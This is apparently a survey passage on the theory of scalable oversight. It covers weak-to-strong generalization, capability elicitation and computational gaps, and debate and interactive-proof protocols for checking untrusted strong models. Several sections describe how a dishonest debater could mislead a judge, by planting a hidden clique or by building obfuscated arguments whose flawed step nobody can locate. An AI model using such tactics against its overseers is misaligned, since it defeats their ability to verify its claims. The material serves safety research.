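Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a formula for how much the student gains. They consider tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. The student chooses the function closest to the supervisor's labels from a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. Fine-tuning only the last layer of a network satisfies this condition. If the set contains the true function, then

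$$\text{student's error}\;\le\;\text{supervisor's error}-\text{misfit},$$

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student and the supervisor.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The supervisor is a point outside the convex set, and the student is the nearest point inside it. The true function is also inside, so the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

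For example, suppose the supervisor's answers contain two uncorrelated errors, one of typical size 1 that the student can represent and one of size 2 that it can't. The supervisor's squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. The student copies the first error and drops the second, so the misfit is 4 and the student's squared error is 1. Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit in experiments on real and synthetic data. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to other measures of error, including the cross-entropy normally used for classification.

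More labels from the same supervisor will not remove the remaining error of 1. With a finite number of labels n, the guarantee is weaker by an amount that shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving that amount takes 16 times as many labels. The limit comes from the training method rather than from computation, since finding the closest linear function is a least-squares problem that computers solve quickly. A student that simply fits the labels keeps every mistake in them that it can represent. A method that uses other evidence might help detect some of those mistakes.

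### Training for too long

If the student can represent all of its supervisor's mistakes, the misfit falls to zero and so does the guaranteed gain. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, generalize this by proving that, for a large family of training objectives, the difference between the student's error and the supervisor's is at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between them. Similarly, if two models give the same answer to 97% of questions, their accuracies can differ by at most three percentage points. A student with unlimited data that fits its labels perfectly therefore ends up exactly as good as its supervisor.

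This is again a limit of the method. More computation would help an overseer facing a computational gap, but it makes this student worse because the student uses it to copy its supervisor more faithfully. Yao and colleagues recommend stopping training early. They also found that some other objectives, such as reverse KL divergence, consistently did better than cross-entropy.

Burns and colleagues measured how much training for too long hurt the student. On the language tasks, using correct labels to choose the best moment to stop raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Using the weak labels to choose the moment recovered only about five of those points. So the student was better partway through ordinary training than at the end, but the weak labels weren't enough to identify the best moment. The remaining ten points could reflect missing information, or a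 fast method might find the right moment from other signs. The confidence loss greatly reduced the benefit of stopping at the ideal time, which suggests that much of the remaining gap came from the training method.

More labels can have the same effect as more training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses simple linear models, where an intermediate number of labels works best. It cites experiments on language models in which adding labels from the weaker model eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger.

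### Easy features and hard features

None of these theorems shows that ordinary training finds a good student. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove that gradient descent finds one for a small neural network. Their data resemble images made of patches. Some patches contain an easy feature that reveals the answer, some contain a hard one, and the rest are noise. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only the easy features, so it is right half the time on images with only hard features.

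The student learns the hard features from images that contain both easy and hard features. The supervisor labels these images correctly because of the easy feature, and the student learns to associate the hard feature with the same label. It can then classify images that its supervisor could not.

In one test, 30% of the images had only hard features. The supervisor should therefore have been wrong on about 15% of all images, and its measured accuracy was 85.1%. The researchers trained students on different numbers of images that it had labelled:

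- With 75 images, the student memorised the noise and did about as well as the supervisor.
- With 2,000, it still fitted every label, mistakes included, but it also learned the hard features well enough to beat the supervisor.
- With 20,000, its accuracy on new images was nearly perfect early in training and then deteriorated as it began to fit the wrong labels.

The theory predicts the difference between the first two results. When training continues until the student fits every label, the outcome depends on

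$$\frac{n\,p^2\,h^4}{\sigma^4 d},$$

where n is the number of images, p the share with both kinds of feature, h the strength of the hard features, σ the noise level and d the number of dimensions. The student beats its supervisor if this quantity is above some constant, and it fails if the quantity is below another. In the test it was about 0.5 with 75 images and 13.5 with 2,000.

A version with real images of handwritten digits, some darkened to make them hard, gave a similar but weaker pattern. The student was 1.4 points worse than its supervisor with 500 images, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. Only the gain with 1,000 images was larger than the variation between runs.

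These failures come from how gradient descent uses the data. Oh and colleagues don't prove that every other algorithm would fail with 75 images. With plenty of images, their result rules out a significant computational gap in this model, because gradient descent with early stopping gets the error close to zero in polynomial time.

But if no image contained both kinds of feature, the problem would be a lack of information. An ideal overseer could still sort the hard images into two groups by their features. But the supervisor's labels would be right half the time in each group, so the overseer couldn't use them to tell which group was which.

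### What unlimited computation can't recover

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove an information limit of this kind for an overseer that must choose which of several weak supervisors to learn from. They assume squared error and a student whose output depends linearly on the labels, so the proof doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network.

One of their examples has three features, u, z and v, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use only u and z. The first supervisor answers 2u + z + v, and the second answers −2u + z − v. The correct answer is either u/2 + v on every question or −(u/2 + v) on every question. The overseer sees the features and both supervisors' answers, which are the same in either case.

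A student trained on the first supervisor's answers learns 2u + z, since it can't represent v. The squared errors are:

| Correct answer | First supervisor | Its student |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −(u/2 + v) | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training makes things worse in one case and better in the other. The best weighting of the two supervisors also changes, from 5:3 to 3:5. The evidence is identical in both cases, so an overseer without correct labels that must say whether training helps will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however much computation it has.

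This limit is purely statistical, and a little new evidence removes it. In the example, the correct answer is never zero, so knowing its sign on a single question is enough. More generally, Li and Cai show that the number of correct labels needed to choose among m supervisors depends on at most m − 1 unresolved quantities, rather than on the size of the student's representation. An overseer choosing among five weak models would have at most four such quantities to estimate, however large the student. A few carefully checked answers could therefore help more than many weak labels.

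### Answers that standard methods miss

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) describes the case most like a computational gap. It treats a strong model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as personas, each with its own way of answering. Alignment changes how often the model uses each concept. The weak supervisor demonstrates the right mixture but gives worse answers than the strong model would.

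Training directly on those answers teaches the student the supervisor's mistakes. In a second method, *label refinement*, the strong model is given some of the weak answers and prompted to write better ones, which become the training labels. This helps, but the strong model still partly relies on its old concepts. Suppose it normally uses the right persona 10% of the time, and the weak examples are 27 times as likely under that persona as under the alternatives. By Bayes' rule, the model then uses the right persona 75% of the time. A quarter of the refined labels still have the wrong persona, and refining more labels the same way doesn't change that proportion.

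A third procedure gets the right answer as the data grow. It identifies the separate concepts from the strong model's outputs, estimates from the weak labels how often the target uses each one, and combines the strong model's versions in those proportions. This requires that the concepts be distinguishable and that each weak version resemble its strong counterpart more than any other. Under these conditions the evidence determines the answer, so a lack of information doesn't explain why the first two methods fall short.

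It is less clear whether the shortfall reflects a computational limit. Somerstep and colleagues call their procedure idealised and say it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. But they don't prove that every fast method fails, and in one of their experiments a fast method worked. They wanted GPT-4o-mini to adopt a persona. Training on weak labels made its answers less accurate, while refinement kept them accurate but didn't fully transfer the persona. They then sorted the strong model's outputs into groups with a standard clustering algorithm and trained on the group most similar to the weak examples. This fast approximation of the third procedure transferred the persona without reducing accuracy, so the shortfall in that experiment came from the training method rather than a computational limit.

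Their test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is harder to interpret. Three small models, each fine-tuned on good solutions, supplied the weak labels for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which failed to learn mathematical reasoning when trained on them directly. Refinement did better, but not as well as an "oracle". The oracle in this test was GPT-3.5-Turbo trained on solutions written by GPT-4o, rather than the third procedure. GPT-4o is a stronger model, and its solutions may have contained information that the weak labels lacked. The cause of the shortfall is therefore uncertain, as it was in the 2023 experiment.

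To blame computation for part of a measured shortfall, researchers would need to show that the weak labels and the strong model determine the answer and that no fast method can find it. Somerstep and colleagues have shown that the answer is determined in their mixture model. Hardness results for noisy labels show that fast methods fail for other kinds of error, but nobody has yet proved both conditions for the mistakes that real weak models make.

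## Can pretraining or more detailed feedback remove the hardness?

Most of these lower bounds assume a learner that knows nothing about the answer except what it learns from its data. A pretrained model may already have the ability an overseer wants to use. The labels then only need to indicate which ability to apply, and this could take much less information and searching than learning the ability from scratch.

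### How little training brings out an ability

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measured how little training this takes. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters in a pretrained model closed up to 50% of the gap to a fully fine-tuned copy, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families.

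In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 parameters (26 bytes in total), after which an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 solved 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Fine-tuning on worked solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. One likely reason is that worked solutions also teach the model their wording, while a reward only indicates which of the model's own answers were right.

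The model must already be capable enough. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave a 32-billion-parameter model substantial reasoning performance, but models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse.

However, a search over few parameters can still be hard. Twenty-six bytes can take about 4 × 10⁶² different values, far too many to try, which is why nobody could find a 26-byte encryption key by guessing.

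Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested a very simple search method. They added random noise to a pretrained model's weights thousands of times, scored each altered copy on training questions, and answered new questions by a vote among the best 50 copies. With equal training computation, this mostly matched or beat standard post-training methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters. On some tasks, the single best copy did well alone, and choosing one copy out of 5,000 takes only about 12 bits of information.

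Gan and Isola also measured the share of random changes that improve a model's score by a given amount. This share rose steadily as models grew from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. In small models, good changes were so rare that finding them required a structured method such as gradient descent. Some of the improvement in large models came from formatting answers correctly rather than reasoning better, so these results overstate how much ability random search can bring out.

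### Eliciting compared with teaching

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that helps distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one. Let ℓᵢ be the model's log loss on training example i just before it trains on that example, and let L be the finished model's average loss on new examples. The *excess description length* is

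$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L\right).$$

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions at chance, with a loss of one bit per question, until it learns the task and its loss drops to 0.1 bits. The EDL is 4.5 bits if learning the task takes five examples and 4,500 bits if it takes 5,000.

Elicitation can be quick because the model may only have to choose among a few interpretations of the task. It could reasonably answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example may show which kind of answer the user wants. Teaching takes longer when a task involves many separate facts. If each example covers one of 1,000 facts at random, it takes about 7,500 examples on average to see them all. In experiments, *Bits That Count* (2026) found that elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level. In many cases,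 a few bits from a single example were enough to reach much of a model's best performance.

But EDL depends on the training algorithm, so a low EDL doesn't mean that the data contain little to learn. If gradient descent fails to learn a parity function, the model's loss stays at one bit per example throughout training and the EDL is zero, as it would be for random labels.

### Hints that leave the search hard

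A hint can contain a lot of information and still be of little use to an efficient overseer. *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (Brennan and Bresler, 2020) studies versions of planted clique in which the solver learns something about the clique's location. In one version, the solver sees the vertices divided into k equal groups and knows that each group contains exactly one of the k clique members.

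In a graph with a million vertices and a clique of 100, this hint supplies about 140 bits, reducing the number of possible locations from about 2¹⁴⁶⁸ to 2¹³²⁹. But each vertex still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of belonging to the clique. The hint only rules out cliques with two members in the same group. Brennan and Bresler conjecture that when k is well below √n, no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the clique even with this hint.

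Naming seven of the clique's members supplies only about 93 bits, yet it helps much more. The solver can discard every vertex not connected to all seven, which leaves the other 93 members and about 7,800 outsiders. Fast methods can find those 93 members because their number exceeds the square root of the number of remaining vertices, which is about 89. With 20 named members, the solver needs no further algorithm, because the vertices connected to all 20 are the other 80 members and, on average, one outsider.

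Brennan and Bresler judge whether a hint leaves the problem hard by considering two cliques drawn independently from all the locations the hint allows. Their conjecture requires that the probability that the cliques share s members falls very quickly as s grows, at first at least as fast as 2^(−s²). With the groups, two such cliques share 0.01 members on average. Once the solver knows seven members, the two cliques always share at least those seven.

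Brennan and Bresler make this conjecture only for a few kinds of hint. Their evidence is that low-degree polynomials and statistical query algorithms fail, so it has the same weaknesses as other evidence of that type. Cryptographers have proved that learning with errors stays hard when some information about the secret leaks, but whether the same holds for planted clique was still open in 2020.

What a model learns in pretraining could be like either hint. For example, knowing that a backdoor usually involves at most one function per file may not help much in finding it, but knowing a few of the functions involved might make the rest easy to find.

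### Showing the intermediate steps

An overseer can also give more detailed feedback. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, showed what this does for parity functions. In their problem, the answer depends on a hidden half of the input bits. Suppose there are eight bits and the hidden ones are the second, third, sixth and seventh. The supervisor labels the parity of each pair, with 0 for even and 1 for odd, and then the parity of those two results:

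| Input | Bits 2 and 3 | Bits 6 and 7 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10110110 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 01101001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11000101 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The learner doesn't see the column headings. If it sees only the answers, it has to choose among 70 possible sets of four bits. The intermediate labels let it work on one column at a time. Only 28 pairs of bits could explain the first column, and the three rows above already rule out most of them. Each later column is likewise the parity of two earlier symbols, either input bits or intermediate labels.

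With eight bits, this saves nothing, since there are 109 pairs to check across the three columns. With 256 bits, there are about 6 × 10⁷⁵ possible sets but only about 6.5 million pairs to check across 127 columns.

Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network trained with these steps learns the parity in a number of updates polynomial in the number of bits. Without the steps, full gradient descent needs exponentially many. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It easily learned the 32-bit problem with the steps but had learned nothing after more than two million updates without them.

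When the trained model works alone, small errors in the steps add up, but only modestly. The chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, so if each of 127 steps fails 0.01% of the time, the answer is wrong at most 1.3% of the time.

Gaussian elimination learns parities quickly from correct answers, so this result shows a weakness of gradient descent rather than a computational gap. But steps also help when labels are noisy, where no known polynomial-time algorithm can learn the parity from answers alone. Suppose each of the 127 labels is independently wrong 10% of the time. The XOR of the right pair of earlier symbols still matches its label at least 75% of the time, because at most three noisy labels are involved, while the XOR of a wrong pair matches half the time. A thousand examples are enough to identify the right pair for every column.

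Wies and colleagues also show that a network can efficiently learn any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, if the supervisor labels the intermediate steps. Any such function breaks down into a polynomial number of simple logical operations, and the supervisor labels the result of each one. They also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any polynomial-time algorithm to learn from answers alone, even slightly better than chance.

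### Learning from chains of thought

A language model produces each step by applying the same rule to everything written so far. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) analysed this kind of learner. A rule f takes a string and returns the next symbol. The model applies the rule T times. The last symbol it produces is the answer, and the ones it produces before that are the chain of thought.

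With a finite set of candidate rules F, the number of question–answer pairs that suffice for an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\log|F|+\log\frac1\delta\right).$$

This number doesn't depend on the length of the chain. Joshi and colleagues consider, for example, rules that compare a weighted sum of the last d bits with a threshold. When d is 100, about 290,000 pairs are enough for 95% accuracy with 95% confidence. An ideal overseer could therefore learn the task without seeing any of the steps.

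Joshi and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm, and so no efficient overseer, can in general learn these threshold rules from answers alone, assuming that certain shallow circuits are hard to learn. That assumption follows from several standard ones in cryptography, including the hardness of inverting RSA.

If the learner sees the whole chain, each symbol provides an example of the rule, pairing the string so far with the symbol that came next. A thousand chains of 50 symbols provide 50,000 such examples, and standard linear programming quickly finds weights that fit them all. The computational gap disappears because the learner no longer has to infer the symbols between the question and the answer.

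However, someone has to supply the steps, and a supervisor that can label every intermediate parity already knows the hidden subset. Step-by-step feedback is more useful when a supervisor can judge individual steps but can't solve the whole problem. The steps must also be the ones that lead to the answer, since a plausible explanation written afterwards might not make the underlying rule easier to find.

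### When the base model rarely finds a good answer

In reinforcement learning, the model proposes answers and the overseer only grades them. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that the computation this takes depends on how often the base model, before this training, already gives good answers. Their measure is the *coverage coefficient*,

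$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\ast(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)},$$

where π_base(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives answer y to question x, and π* is the best model that training could produce without moving too far from the base model. Roughly, C is the number of answers one must draw from the base model before a good one appears.

Suppose a solution has 20 steps and only one correct version. If the base model gets each step right 90% of the time, a fully correct solution appears about once in 8 attempts. At 50% per step, it appears about once in a million attempts, and at 10%, once in 10²⁰.

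Foster and colleagues study models in which training adjusts only d weights on fixed features, much like retraining the last layer of a network. A number of graded answers polynomial in d is enough, however poor the coverage. But any algorithm that uses so few grades must draw at least about C samples from the model, up to a ceiling set by how far training is allowed to move the model. So the grades can contain enough information to find the best model even when no fast algorithm of this kind can find it.

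The proof uses a case where only one of many possible answers is good. An algorithm can keep sampling from the base model until that answer appears, or it can search for weights that make the answer likely, but the number of attempts this search needs grows exponentially with d. The bound needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only algorithms that learn about the model by sampling from it. It also concerns a worst case in which poor answers give little indication of where the good one is, and real tasks often give more guidance.

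Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs few grades and runs in time polynomial in C. When the best model can generate its answers one symbol at a time, they show that exploring step by step replaces C with a similar coefficient for individual steps. In the hardest version of the 20-step example, the per-step coefficient is 10, while C is 10²⁰.

### Few candidates or a hard search

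Random changes to weights and random samples from a model succeed under similar conditions. If each attempt works with probability p, success takes about 1/p attempts. Elicitation needs only a small search when 1/p stays manageable as tasks get larger and the overseer can recognise success. The search becomes hard again when a task requires many correct choices in a row and nobody can check the work before the end. If the model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, an overseer that can check only complete solutions needs about a million of them, while one that can check each step needs about 40 single-step attempts.

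Pretraining also can't supply a secret that somebody chose afterwards. The training data contain many examples of people explaining what they want, so a model may need little guidance to judge what a user intended. But the data contain no specific information about a backdoor that someone hid at random in code after the model was trained. A hardness result for such backdoors would apply to a pretrained model too, because the model is an efficient algorithm.

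Even an easy search needs evidence that distinguishes the candidates. The random-guessing experiments scored candidates against correct answers, which an overseer with only a weak supervisor doesn't have. If the overseer scores them against the supervisor's labels instead, a candidate that copies the supervisor's mistakes will score higher than one that is always right.

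## Can an untrusted strong model help the overseer across the gap?

An overseer that can't do a search itself may still be able to check the result. Suppose an untrusted model picks out 100 vertices in a million-vertex graph and claims that they form a clique. The overseer looks up all 4,950 pairs, and if every pair has an edge, the claim is true. The overseer can confirm this without trusting the model or knowing how it found the clique. The 100 vertices are a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that makes a claim easy to check.

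Nobody knows a short proof of the opposite claim, that a purely random graph of this size contains no clique of 100 vertices, and the eigenvalue method can't rule out cliques this small. Two competing models, Alice and Bob, can still settle the question. Alice claims that there is no such clique, and Bob disputes this. The overseer acts as judge and asks Bob to name one. Bob wins if he can, and otherwise Alice wins. If both models can search exhaustively, the verdict is always right, because Bob would have found any such clique.

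Now suppose Alice planted a clique and remembers where it is, but claims there is none. Bob is honest but has limited time. The best known algorithms for cliques this small need very roughly 10²⁵ steps on a million vertices. If the clique size grows only as the cube root of the number of vertices, the planted clique conjecture implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the clique or even reliably detect it. So Bob fails the challenge, and the judge wrongly rules for Alice. Alice could also have won honestly by naming the clique, so a reward for winning gives her no reason to prefer the truth.

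### Checking what someone else has learned

Noisy labels can also make a rule hard to find but easy to check. No known fast algorithm can find a hidden parity on 200 bits when 10% of the labels are wrong. But if a prover names the subset of bits, the overseer can test it on 500 new examples. The right subset will agree with about 450 of the labels, and a wrong one with about 250.

Checking that a rule is the best available is harder than measuring its error. A rule that is wrong on 15% of examples might be excellent or poor, depending on how well other rules of the same kind do. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies provers that must convince a verifier that a rule's error is within ε of the lowest possible in a given class of rules. If the verifier knows that some rule in the class is perfect, it only needs to test the proposed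 rule on about 1/ε² examples, however large the class. Otherwise, it also needs evidence that no other rule in the class does much better, which is a claim of absence, like the claim that a graph has no clique.

Sometimes that evidence is simple. Suppose each rule declares a program unsafe if its risk score exceeds some cut-off. The prover points out that 10% of all programs are unsafe with scores below 0.4, while another 10% are safe with scores above 0.6. Any cut-off low enough to catch a program in the first group also flags every program in the second as unsafe. Every cut-off therefore gets at least 10% of programs wrong, and the verifier can confirm the two percentages from a modest sample.

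Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to rules that combine d separate cut-offs. The verifier needs about √d examples to check all d pieces of evidence together, whereas learning such a rule takes about d. With 10,000 cut-offs, the verifier needs roughly 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee is slightly weaker, since the rule's error may be up to twice the lowest possible, plus ε. They also constructed a class of rules for which verification takes about as many examples as learning, whatever the prover does.

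Those savings are in examples. Another of their protocols saves computation, for rules that combine a small number of parity functions. The verifier sees only random examples, but the prover can obtain labels for inputs of its choice. It works as follows:

1. The verifier runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the important parities but needs labels for particular inputs. It asks the prover for these labels.
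2. The verifier designs its questions so that it already knows a random subset of the answers from its own examples, which lets it detect a dishonest prover.
3. Once it has the important parities, the verifier estimates how much weight to give each one, using only its own examples.

The prover and verifier both run in polynomial time, and even a prover with unlimited computation has only a small probability of making the verifier accept a bad rule. The verifier doesn't have to learn parities from random noisy examples, but the prover needs more powerful access to the labels. In oversight, this would mean that the strong model could get the supervisor's verdict on any example it constructed. The protocol also establishes only agreement with the labels, so it can't reveal a mistake that the supervisor makes consistently.

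### Debate between unlimited opponents

The argument over the missing clique is a very short example of debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models this way, with a human deciding who wins. To analyse this, they replaced the human with a polynomial-time procedure H that reads the question q and the debaters' statements. Under perfect play, Alice wins exactly when

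$$\exists x_0\;\forall x_1\;\exists x_2\cdots\;H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1,$$

which means that Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until H rules in her favour. With one statement from Alice, the judge can settle any question in NP, such as whether a graph contains a clique of a given size. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

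For example, Alice might state how many primes there are below some 200-bit number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 200 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does only that test and some arithmetic, but Bob has to know which half contains the error, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

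The theorem therefore helps the judge across the computational gap only by assuming that the debaters don't face it. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. Their hope for real debates rests on a separate claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say only experiments can test in a given setting. In their own small experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

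Judges don't need to read much of the debate either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. Suppose a circuit of s simple logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes the address of a gate that she got wrong. The judge reads the address, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, for a total of

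$$\log_2 s+3$$

bits. For a circuit with a trillion gates, that is about 43 bits. With an unlimited debater opposing the model that claims to have a clique, the judge would likewise need to check only one allegedly missing edge instead of all 4,950.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions a judge can settle by inspecting a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the question's length, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomial amount of advice fixed for each n. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge needs at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 for a million-bit question. They suggest that about 20 is also enough, but the theorem allows a constant multiple of log n. These results again assume debaters with unlimited computation, and they leave open how many bits a judge would need if the debaters' computation were limited.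 Finding the error for the judge to look at is therefore a bigger obstacle than the human's reading time.

### Errors that nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that this requirement had failed in debates between people. In arguments about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often break a false claim into many plausible steps. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but couldn't tell which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this an *obfuscated argument*.

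Factoring provides an example. A standard test can quickly show that the product of two large random primes isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of the ten assertions is false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to make progress on factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one divides the chosen range into ten more, and after six rounds the chance that every guess was right is one in a million.

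The planted clique is worse for the honest debater than an obfuscated argument in one respect, because Bob can't tell that Alice's conclusion is wrong. Another difference is that Alice knows exactly where the error is, whereas the dishonest debater in an obfuscated argument may know no more about this than the honest one.

A judge can't reject every argument in which one debater alleges an error without locating it, because a dishonest critic can make the same allegation about a long, correct argument. In the factoring example, the honest debater might persuade the judge that searching through ranges is a suspicious way to argue about primes. But Barnes and Christiano found no comparable warning sign in the physics arguments. They concluded that debate between limited models may only be trustworthy when the argument is small enough to check in full, or robust enough that a few errors wouldn't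 change its conclusion. Later protocols use one of these conditions.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires Alice to write out her entire argument as a computation of T steps, some of which consult human judgment. Bob reads the steps and points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If human answers are consistent, the judge needs a constant number of them, however large T is. The honest debater's running time is about T log T, only slightly more than the computation itself takes. The guarantee holds even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computation.

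This prevents obfuscation because Alice can't leave any step unexplained. To defend the claim that a range contains no factors, she would have to write out a check of every number in it, which would take far too long. If she skips some numbers, Bob can point to the gap. An honest debater arguing that the number is composite could write out the standard test and a proof that it is correct.

Because human judgments often vary, Alice reports probabilities in another version of the protocol. For example, in a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice might exclude a study and say there is a 75% chance that a human would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this figure, the judge puts the question to human raters and compares their answers with it. The number of ratings grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final answer depends on small changes in the probabilities.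 If K is constant, so is the number of ratings, but even with K = 1 the published protocol would need about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. When small changes accumulate over the whole argument, K can be as large as T, and the protocol saves nothing.

The judge doesn't have to repeat a long computation, but the debaters must carry it out and explain every step in a form that humans could check. If the argument depends on something hard to find, such as a clique or a good plan, the time limit applies only after the debater has found it. The protocol doesn't help with the claim that a graph has no clique of 100 vertices, since nobody knows a polynomial-length argument for Alice to write out.

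### When one prover is enough

Debate needs two models of similar ability and an incentive for at least one of them to be truthful. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true statement in PSPACE. But the proof requires a complete mathematical description of the computation, so it fails when the computation consults an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Human judgment is usually such a black box.

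No single-prover protocol can handle every computation of this kind. If the result depends on thousands of unpredictable human answers all being right, the verifier has to check every one. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, therefore consider *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. One of their protocols has three main steps:

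1. The prover carries out the computation and records every question to the human and every answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from changing any entry later.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation reaches the claimed result with these recorded answers.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, puts those questions to a human, and compares the answers.

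Suppose a contract review relies on 10,000 human judgments and can tolerate 1% of them being wrong. The verifier checks 200. If more than 100 of the recorded judgments are wrong, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most about 14%, and repeating the protocol reduces that chance.

Computational hardness helps the overseer here, because a prover that could break the cryptography could also forge the record. Chen and colleagues also have protocols for robust computations that are secure against provers with unlimited computation, but these need more interaction and more work from the verifier. When a low-degree polynomial describes the oracle's answers, Chen and colleagues need only one query to the oracle, assuming that a certain lattice problem is hard.

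In all of these protocols, the prover does the long computation, and the overseer must already have a description of it. Chen and colleagues leave open how to supervise a task that the overseer doesn't know how to specify. They also haven't tested which real oversight tasks are robust enough.

### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, also rely on robustness, but they don't require anyone to write out the full argument. Bob no longer has to find the error. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

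1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into q subclaims, and Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false among them.
3. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. Alice bets on whether his earlier figure was too high or too low by comparison, and she gains or loses in proportion to the difference.
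4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it.
5. At the last level, a human judgment settles the bet.

In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. These probabilities still imply that the number isn't prime, so they are consistent with his first estimate. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she will usually choose a range without one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she divides that range again, the error falls to about 0.01. So she has little to gain from an argument whose error neither of them can locate.

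Bob could also use this tactic against a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about every step. To prevent this, the protocol raises the stakes in each round and requires Alice's argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, we have

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\le\rho\,\varepsilon,$$

however the errors are correlated. Suppose a conclusion rests on three true subclaims. If it needs all three, ρ is 3, because the errors could occur on separate occasions and each would overturn it. If it needs only two of the three, ρ is 1.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a medical literature in which two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

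An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument earns an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times she breaks a claim down. With three subclaims at each of ten levels, the argument rests on about 59,000 basic facts. This minimum is about 1/86 if every conclusion needs two of its three subclaims, but only about 1/177,000 if it needs all three. A reward that small would have little effect on training.

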